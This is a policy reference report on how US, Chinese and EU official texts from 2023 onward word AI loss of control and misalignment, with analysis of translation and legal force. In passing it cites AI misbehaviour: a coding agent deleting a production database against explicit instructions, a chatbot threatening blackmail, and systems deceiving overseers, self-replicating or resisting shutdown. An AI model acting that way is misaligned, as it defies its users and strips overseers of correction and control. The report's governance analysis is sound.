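# Loss of control and misalignment in official US, Chinese and EU definitions of AI risk, 2023 to 2026

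## What loss of control and misalignment mean, and how to tell whether a government recognises them

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. Both differ from misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system for a bad purpose and the system does what that person asks. Since late 2023, the United States, China and the European Union have each published texts that list the dangers they see in AI. Only some of these texts mention loss of control, in wording that ranges from a passing phrase to a legal definition.

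The wording matters because states cannot agree to prevent a risk that one of them does not recognise. Ahead of a US-Chinese dialogue on AI planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use the meeting to share their concerns about losing control of the most advanced models. Loss of control is an appealing topic partly because other safety topics divide states more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI chips, says that states disagree on notions of safety such as bias and misinformation, but that there is relatively more agreement that a loss of control should be avoided. It calls even this narrower idea "somewhat nebulous".

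Specialists have begun to work on the vocabulary itself. In February 2025 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution held a round of unofficial US-Chinese talks in Munich. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the participants exchanged 20 terms for AI risks, and each side then gave its own definitions of nine of them.

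### The international definition

The closest thing to a common definition comes from a scientific review that governments launched at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Independent experts write it, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. The 2026 edition lists China and the EU among the nominating bodies, but not the United States. The review carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so taking part does not mean that a state has adopted the definition.

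The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI system running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". General-purpose systems are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), replaces the last part of the definition with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This more clearly covers cases where people know how to regain control but would find it extremely difficult. For example, if engineers could remove a rogue system only by rebuilding a national computer network, the case would clearly meet the 2026 definition, but one could argue that it didn't meet the 2025 definition because there was a clear path to regaining control.

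*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to such events on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The older wording remains in the glossary of the 2026 edition, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated August, still uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". A government that borrows the international definition could therefore adopt either version.

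Both editions concentrate on active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system must have the capabilities to do this and a propensity to use them against human intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Passive loss of control is the slower kind, in which people hand over decisions to systems too fast or too opaque to check, or stop checking because they trust the results.

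Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The most common weakness was external validity, meaning whether a result from an artificial test carries over to real use, and no study scored high on it. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the judgement is based on systems well behind the models of late 2026. If a government leaves loss of control off its list of risks, the text alone will rarely show whether it looked at thin evidence and discounted it or never considered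 the idea.

### Misalignment without loss of control, and the reverse

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. It does not specify whether those intentions are those of developers, users, a particular community or society at large. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues that party's objectives. By that definition, a model can be aligned to the company that built it and misaligned to the government that regulates it, so it matters whose objectives a ministry means when it writes about "alignment".

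Misalignment can arise in training even when nobody intends harm. Developers may reward a poor proxy for what they want, or a system may learn the wrong goal from correct examples. In one experiment that both editions describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of to the coin.

A misaligned system can stay under control. An early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, expose and ruin them. Nobody had intended such output, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still change it or switch it off. Uuk and colleagues write that a system will remain controllable if it robustly pursues its developers' aims, and may still be controllable if it does not, provided the safety measures around it are strong enough.

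People can also lose control of an AI system that is not misaligned. A grid operator, for example, might hand the balancing of supply and demand to an AI system that does the job exactly as its designers meant. Over the years, the system's decisions could become so fast and intricate that staff can no longer follow them or step in. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They draw on safety engineering, where accidents often come from interactions between sound components, and argue that a group of AI systems may drift into a hazardous state even when each one operates as its trainers intended.

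Deliberate release involves both misuse and loss of control. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that one motivated person could instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Giving that instruction is misuse, but once the system follows it, the system no longer obeys anyone. A text that deals only with malicious users would cover the misuse but not the resulting loss of control.

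### The dispute over the definition

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could act on and reported that none exists. They did not find one in other safety-critical industries either, which use the term for different things. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, in the car industry a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended path, and in the nuclear sector either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

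They then compared the two AI definitions with the broadest consultation behind them, the 2025 international wording and the wording in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Their test case was a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The event fits the EU wording because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it falls outside the international wording because regaining control was simple. Two governments could therefore both write "loss of control" into a joint statement when one means an event like the wiped database and the other means the end of human authority.

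The Apollo team's remedy was to grade the concept. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss of control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic damage served as the measure for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

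Human extinction, which they priced at roughly $550 trillion, scores 100. The lower dividing line scores 62, or about $1.4 billion in today's money, and comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Events below that line, which they call Deviation, cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control, above the line, causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control, at the top, is maximally severe and permanent.

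The bands are useful vocabulary, and later writers have adopted them, but they are weaker as measurement. The team had no separate figures for persistence and used the same dollar estimate on both axes, so the graph cannot show an event that is mild but impossible to stop, or severe but brief. All 12 scenarios are estimated at $30 billion or more, which leaves the Deviation band empty, although the wiped database, the only real event in the comparison, seems to belong there. The team describes its boundaries as inexact and its graph as experimental.

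An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, made the same complaint, calling the term "poorly defined to date". The specialist thought it covered a very wide spectrum. On a loose reading, a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails already qualifies. The 2026 international wording settles a question Stix and colleagues had raised about whether cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive count. (Stix was also in the writing group for that edition.) The wording still doesn't cover smaller incidents, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish present-day misbehaviour from the scenarios they mean.

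In the summer of 2026, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, arguing that the literature describes how people might lose control without first establishing what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, this requires the capacity to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough resources to deal with obstacles; and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall goal. If any of these fails, control can be lost. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough, and AI far below superhuman level can cause this loss.

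The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* briefly defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways, so the charge that nobody defines control is too sweeping. Chin and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The phrase "outside of anyone's control" obscures this. If a security ministry can shut a model down but no court, company or citizen can influence it, there is no loss of control under the international definition. However, Chin and colleagues' own definition is too wide for comparing official texts. It would cover almost any disruption to people's plans, so almost any government could claim to have recognised the risk.

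### Four things that official texts call control

Government documents use the word "control" for at least four different things. Only one is the risk at issue here, in which an AI system's own behaviour creates the danger and the people responsible for the system cannot correct or stop it.

Human oversight is a duty on designers and users to ensure that a person can supervise, correct or stop a system. It may serve ordinary purposes, such as catching a wrong diagnosis or making someone accountable for a refused loan. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025 by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for a "human control system". A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) treats that passage as part of a discussion of loss of control. This reading is fair because the framework describes that danger elsewhere. Without such a description, the same passage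 would be much weaker evidence that the government recognises loss of control.

In military texts, human control means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use a weapon. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons uses the term in this sense. It covers only who makes that decision, so a commander could keep the final say over a launch even if engineers had lost all ability to correct the model advising the commander.

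"Control" can also mean a state's control over who may obtain a technology, as with export controls on chips. Framework 2.0 has an entry on losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which concerns the risk that terrorists will extract that knowledge from AI models. This is misuse, because the model is answering the questions people put to it.

### Shikong, kekong and anquan

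Translation adds to the confusion. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military lawyer Li Qiang, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* (失控), the Chinese term for loss of control, as applied to AI. Li writes that the term has two dimensions in general usage: a thing no longer works according to the rules or to human wishes, or humans lose the ability to manage it. For AI, Li proposes a definition that is met if either a system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

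Because "or" joins the two halves of Li's definition, meeting the first half is enough, and that half describes misalignment. The chatbot that threatened a professor would therefore count as *shikong*, although it falls far short of loss of control in the international sense. Li's proposal is one scholar's entry in a university glossary and binds no official, but it shows that two careful translators could interpret the term very differently.

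The word *shikong* also does not reliably mark the passages about AI escaping human control. In the extracts from Framework 2.0 that Tsinghua CISS reproduces, it appears in the heading of the entry on weapons knowledge. The entry about an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for power is instead headed *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control". Another passage, on risks that threaten human survival, does use *shikong* for AI itself. A search for *shikong* alone would therefore find a misuse risk but miss the clearest description of an AI escaping.

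*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable" and usually appears in a list of approved qualities for technology. It can refer to keeping an AI under human command or to controlling its output. In the glossary, for example, guardrails filter a model's answers to keep the generated content *kekong*, compliant and safe. A call for controllable AI may therefore be about what a chatbot is allowed to write.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, explains that in English, safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns threats to the system from its surroundings. Britain signalled a change of emphasis when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but a Chinese translation using *anquan* for both words would hide that change.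 Zhao proposes that researchers use *anbao* (安保) for security, without changing the titles of laws and standards.

Translators make their own choice between "safe" and "secure". The China Daily describes one aim of Framework 2.0 as AI that is "safe" and trustworthy. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a news item from a digital policy project, uses "secure" for the same aim and "security" in the framework's name. An English reader could think they describe different policies.

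Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, suspect that translation is only part of the problem. They measured which words cluster around "safety" and *anquan* in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025, scoring how much more often two words appear within 15 words of each other than chance would predict. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242), where "evaluation" was close behind (0.226). They conclude that the three powers use the same words to govern different things, so agreement on wording can hide the lack of a shared subject.

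The warning is sound for the single word "safety". But the small gap between "stability" and "evaluation" is weak evidence for a theory of the Chinese state, and word clusters cannot show whether a document discusses a particular risk. The same document can tie *anquan* to social order and also describe an AI escaping its operators' control, so checking for a risk requires reading the passages themselves.

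### Two scales for reading official texts

The following chapters place each text on two scales devised for this reference. No government or treaty body uses them. The first is the level of wording.

| Level of wording | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on people losing control of an AI system, and no rule that points to it |
| Implied | A remedy or a general phrase, such as human oversight or "controllable" AI, or a mention of misaligned behaviour alone |
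| Named | The danger that an AI system escapes human control, in whatever words, without an account of what counts |
| Defined | An account that lets a reader sort cases into loss of control and everything else |

The word *anquan* or "safety" alone is not enough to rate a text above "absent". Passages about weapons decisions, or about keeping a technology from people who might misuse it, do not count towards the level either.

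The second scale is legal force. Political statements, such as a declaration by heads of government, have the least force, since signatories risk little beyond their reputations by breaking them. Guidance is more detailed and tells companies or agencies what they ought to do, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. An authority or a court can compel someone to meet an enforceable duty, which has the most legal force.

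A text can rank high on one scale and low on the other, because how explicitly it describes the risk is separate from its legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025, contains a seven-part definition of loss of control, quoted in full by Stix and colleagues, but a bill binds nobody until Congress passes it. A statute that required every hospital to fit its diagnostic AI with an off switch, but gave no reason, would be fully enforceable but would only imply the risk.

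## 2023: The Bletchley Declaration and the first national wordings

Within two weeks in the autumn of 2023, China, the United States and an international summit each produced a text that touches on human control over AI. President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. On 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The EU's own wording followed in 2024, when its legislators copied a phrase from the Declaration into the AI Act.

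### The sentence on control in the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published as host, is mostly about the benefits of AI, international cooperation and harms in areas such as housing, employment and health. The passage on control is in the fourth paragraph, which covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, as well as some narrower systems that could cause harm. In that paragraph, the signatories accept that "substantial risks" may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

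The word "unintended" contrasts with "intentional misuse", so a government that endorses this wording accepts that an AI system can cause serious harm when nobody wants it to. This is a concession, because a state could instead hold that AI is only as dangerous as the people who use it. The same paragraph later warns of catastrophic harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". But "unintended" does not distinguish a system that works against its operators from an ordinary software fault. It also fits badly with deliberate release, where a person instructs a system to ignore everyone from then on, because that person intends the loss of control.

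"Issues of control" is the vaguest part of the phrase. It could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can ever shut down, and the signatories do not specify who ought to be in control. The British hosts used a plainer term, "loss of control". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper on the scope of the meeting, names two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. The UK Government's statement as chair, written after the summit, lists loss of control among the potential harms that participants found particularly pressing. The text that all the countries agreed does not contain the word "loss". These documents do not show whether any delegation objected to it. The drafters may have wanted a phrase that also covered smaller failures.

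The last part, "relating to alignment with human intent", narrows the concern to how an AI system behaves, rather than who may buy the technology or who decides to fire a weapon. Read strictly, it also leaves out an AI that does what its designers meant but has become too fast or complex for anyone to supervise. "Relating to" leaves open whether misalignment causes the control problem or is the problem. The signatories also do not specify whose intent they mean, so two governments that disagree about whether an AI should follow its developer, its user or the state could both endorse the phrase. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, pointed out that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

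The sentence gives control and misuse equal rank, but the text around it emphasises misuse. The signatories attribute both problems partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. Misuse in these areas is easy to picture, such as a criminal asking a model for help with a cyberattack, but the Declaration has no comparable example of people losing control.

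The declaration mentions control again in a passage on the responsibilities of those who develop and use AI. The signatories encourage "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This passage does not mention alignment, so "issues of control" could cover any failure of control. The passage creates no duty and sets no minimum for what a plan must contain.

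The governments' promises to each other are also loose. They agreed to work on identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern", which leaves open whether loss of control will be one of them. They also accepted that each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

The Declaration belongs at the bottom of the "named" level on the scale of wording. It presents problems of control as a source of danger, and its reference to alignment ties that danger to the behaviour of the AI itself. It gives no definition or scenario for deciding whether a particular incident counts. As a political statement, it is not legally binding.

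### What the delegates discussed but did not write down

Delegates at Bletchley discussed loss of control in much more detail than the Declaration suggests. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired a roundtable on it on the first day. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries from the roundtable chairs, current systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompts, generally failed when they had to plan towards a goal over time, and had little ability to act in the real world. The summary adds that future models were likely to improve in all three respects.

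The group found it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from a future model that was "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The summary raises the possibility of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, but warns that these would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round them.

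None of this is in the Declaration. Britain published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, not as government policy, and they do not attribute views to particular countries, so they are weak evidence of what the United States or China accepted. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a separate roundtable on unpredictable advances, but that does not make its summary a Chinese government position.

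The chair's summary of the discussion notes only that there are decisions people should not hand to an AI system, and that society needs to work out how to avoid relying on AI too much. Later accounts sometimes make the discussion sound more decisive than it was. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that delegates "resolved to define" a set of such decisions.

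### Executive Order 14110: evading control as a dangerous capability

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is more precise than the Declaration, partly because it had to identify which companies would report to the government. It does this by defining a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally through self-supervision, meaning without labels that people have added by hand;
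- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts during training;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or would do so after easy modification.

The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk: by making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use CBRN weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

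Any one of these is enough, so a model could qualify because of its capacity for deception even if it had no weapons-related capabilities. The definition concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so a model that could mislead its overseers would qualify even if it had never done so. The order also covers models whose developers have tried to block users from the dangerous capabilities. The deception example does not cover passive loss of control, where people stop checking a system that has not deceived anyone.

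The phrase "permitting the evasion" leaves some doubt about who does the evading. It could describe a model that escapes its operators, or one that helps a company hide its activities from a regulator, which would be misuse. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, later adopted the first reading. NTIA's *Glossary* for a report on downloadable foundation models explains in a footnote that the provision refers to the "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems will evade human control, and it describes the results as harms from "loss of control".

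NTIA thought that such harms would probably require more capable systems than those known at the time, with access to more permissions and resources. It added that downloadable models, the subject of its report, complicate this because other people can remove their safeguards, customise them and run them with more permissions than the developer intended. It went no further because AI agents at the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That reason is weaker now, but the footnote is still useful evidence of how a US agency understood the text.

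Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, called all three of the order's examples "somewhat speculative", including misuse for weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. He added that the leading models already showed early signs of abilities that could grow into these risks.

The order belongs at the "named" level. It comes closer to a definition than the Declaration does because it specifies a mechanism, deception or obfuscation. However, it defines a type of model, so an official could use it to assess whether a model could escape oversight, but not whether people have lost control of one.

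### The reporting duty

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting requirement within 90 days. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for purposes of national defence. Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showed that they intended to, would have to give the government three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

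- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them; and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, along with the steps the company had taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies would report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

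The last item on that list is the closest to loss of control, since a system that copies itself to other computers is harder to shut down. The interim list does not mention deception, although deception is central to the definition. It also covers only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication would have had nothing to report about it.

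Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, computing thresholds, rather than the definition, determined in practice who had to report. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general training threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

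Computing power is much easier to measure than a capacity for deception, and a company could not avoid reporting by claiming that its model would not deceive people. But using this measure also meant that the words about evading human control had little practical effect at the start. The enforceable duty was to share information, and the reporting requirement did not oblige a company to keep its model under control or to hold back one that had deceived its testers. The duty also depended on a presidential order, which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

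Other parts of the order give more attention to misuse. The opening principles list biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. A subsection on CBRN threats calls for studies of how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and for screening of synthetic DNA purchases.

US officials also spoke mainly about misuse and present harms. In London on the day of the Declaration, Vice President Kamala Harris named AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as her two examples of threats that could endanger humanity's existence (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She then argued that being wrongfully arrested because of biased facial recognition, or losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm, can feel existential to the person affected. She proposed defining AI safety to cover the "full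 spectrum" of risk, but did not mention an AI system escaping human control.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative: control as an aim

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of proposals to other countries. In one of them, the ministry asks "R&D entities" (organisations that develop AI) to make AI more explainable and predictable, make data more accurate, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The introduction also calls for "controllable" AI and mentions "unpredictable risks" without describing them.

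A government can endorse the aim of keeping AI under human control without saying which risks it has in mind. People could lose control of an AI because a hacker took it over, because its operators were careless, or because the system itself resisted them, and a safeguard against one of these may not work against another. Endorsing the aim therefore does not commit a government to the view that an AI system could resist control, or to testing for that possibility.

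Elsewhere, the Initiative calls on countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and it opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also warns about bias and the theft of personal data. None of these risks involves an AI system working against its operators.

The text calls for countries to "align" the development of AI with "humanity's common values", such as peace and justice. Here the word "align" concerns what people do with the technology, not whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers gave it.

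The Initiative's call for developers to ensure that AI "always" remains under human control can reasonably be read as implying a concern that it might not. The Initiative therefore rates as "implied" rather than "absent", but this wording doesn't describe a danger that comes from the system itself.

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, had come closer to doing so three months earlier, in July, when he told the Security Council that countries should stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) also called on them to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments. A stop button is most useful if a machine might otherwise act against people's wishes. But Zhang also said that whether AI is good or evil depends on how people use and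 regulate it, and he moved directly from risks beyond human control to autonomous killing by machines, which is a military concern. The October text keeps the aim of human control but omits the wild horse comparison and the stop button.

On 23 October Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate the Initiative as a document of the General Assembly. Circulation doesn't make a text binding, so the Initiative remains a political statement. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, repeated its line on human control almost word for word. According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), Wu said that "we" should ensure human control, which is broader than the Initiative's request to research organisations.

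SESEC, a European standardisation project based in China, read the Initiative as consistent with the country's usual emphasis on "security and controllability" in emerging digital technologies. If so, the line could reflect that standard formula as much as any new worry about misaligned AI.

The Initiative had only implied this risk, so China endorsed stronger wording at Bletchley than it had written for itself two weeks earlier. A joint declaration shows what a government is willing to accept, but the government's own documents are better evidence of what it would choose to emphasise.

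| Text | Level of wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Implied | Political statement |
| Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Named | Basis for an enforceable duty to report, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Named | Political statement |

### How people read the Declaration at the time

Those who saw a breakthrough mostly pointed to the signatories. The University of Southampton commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called it a "remarkable feat" to bring China, the EU and the United States together when they seemed to agree on very little else. It added that Wu had also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though the organisers did not publicly acknowledge his attendance at the time.

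Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told the South China Morning Post that the Declaration was "very significant". Sim's report for the newspaper, *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, described it as the first international agreement that both countries had signed since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. That comparison is generous, because the fishing agreement is a binding treaty and the Declaration is not. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the range of signatories showed "far more room for agreement" than people often perceive, but that the test would be whether countries cooperated on concrete steps.

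These reactions are good evidence that China was willing to take part, but much weaker evidence of whether its government took loss of control seriously, since they mostly concern the agreement itself and not the sentence on control. Some Chinese scientists clearly did take it seriously. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, noted a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement on AI's "existential risk to humanity" that called for stricter measures than the Declaration. Meyer cautioned that this was not yet the official Chinese line.

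Other critics objected to the summit's subject. Before it began, more than 100 civil society organisations, trade unions and experts complained in a letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it was too concerned with speculative risks. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they wanted more attention to threats "in the here and now" and to the workers and communities that AI already affects. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar argument in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023). Wachter saw no scientific evidence that AI was on a path to developing a will of its own, and thought the idea distracted from discrimination, job losses and carbon emissions.

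Participants in the roundtable on loss of control had partly conceded the point about evidence. According to the roundtable's summary, they accepted that current models posed no existential risk but concluded that they could not rule out such a risk from future models. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI rejected the choice between present and future harms. He argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* that both come from systems that do not do what people want, so today's failures show what later ones will be like.

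In one collection of reactions, experts disagreed about what the Bletchley Declaration emphasised. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused more on distant risks from human-level AI than on urgent problems such as biased data. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed it as a move away from existential risks "inspired" by science fiction. The complaint about distant risks applies better to the summit's agenda than to the Declaration, which has a paragraph on matters such as fairness, privacy and bias.

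Other critics thought the Declaration lacked substance, regardless of its subject. Cohn called it "heavy on vision" but "light on detail". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observed that countries had agreed on principles without a plan for cooperation, and that the Declaration lagged behind the US order, which used existing law to create binding requirements. Carissa Véliz, also at Oxford, warned in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) that the summit would have failed if it produced only a "toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photographs.

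Forrester's *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* reports that China was not among the countries that agreed to a separate proposal at the summit on testing AI models. This does not prove that China refused, because the British government had wanted to keep China out of some discussions. Meyer reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join sessions where "like-minded countries" were working together.

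## 2024: The risk enters EU law, China's first safety framework and US security policy

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and included the Bletchley wording on control and alignment in the preamble. Ministers at a second summit, in Seoul, had already gone further by describing how an AI system might evade its overseers. In September TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published its first list of AI risks, which included an AI trying to seize control from people. In October President Biden ordered tests of "system autonomy" as part of US national security policy, but did not define the term.

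### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Whether those duties extend to loss of control depends on whether it counts as one. Point 65 of the Act's definitions, which is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
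- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

The article defines 68 terms, but neither loss of control nor misalignment is among them. Loss of control might still qualify as a systemic risk under point 65, which is broadly worded. If a leading model copied itself onto other companies' servers and its developer could not remove the copies, a regulator could argue that only the most capable models can do this, that the threat to public safety was foreseeable, and that the copies were spreading at scale. The developer could reply that copies on other companies' servers are no longer in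 the value chain, and point 65 does not settle the dispute.

The test also becomes stricter as the leading models improve, because point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Under that wording, a model that could evade its operators might meet the definition one year and fall short of it two years later, even if its ability to evade them had not changed.

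Point 63 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, yet a developer could lose control of a model during internal testing. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", in point 49, covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A loss of control that had not yet caused any of these would not meet the definition.

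### Recital 110: the Bletchley phrase and what the EU added

The risk appears in the Act's recitals, where EU legislators explain their reasons in numbered paragraphs before the articles. *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, shares fourteen consecutive words with the Bletchley Declaration, from "potential intentional misuse" to "alignment with human intent". The governments at Bletchley accepted that substantial risks may arise from these sources, while the EU's legislators wrote that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to them.

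That lead-in presents the concern as an international view and adds no finding by the legislators, although the EU had itself endorsed the Declaration. The legislators also kept the phrase's ambiguities, so the recital does not specify whose intent matters or what counts as an issue of control.

The first of the eight items in the recital's list covers both misuse and "issues of control". The fifth is more concrete and covers the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. A model that trains others could pass on aims nobody intended, and the people in charge might not understand why the newer model behaves as it does. The legislators do not explain why either behaviour is dangerous. They also do not connect this item to "issues of control", and the entries between the two cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and tool use.

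Training other models is also often ordinary engineering. Developers use large models to produce training data for smaller ones, and the recital gives no criterion for distinguishing this from dangerous cases.

The paragraph also lists conditions that influence systemic risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its guardrails. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community. This is much smaller than the permanent end of human authority described in some definitions of loss of control.

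### Why a recital has less force than an article

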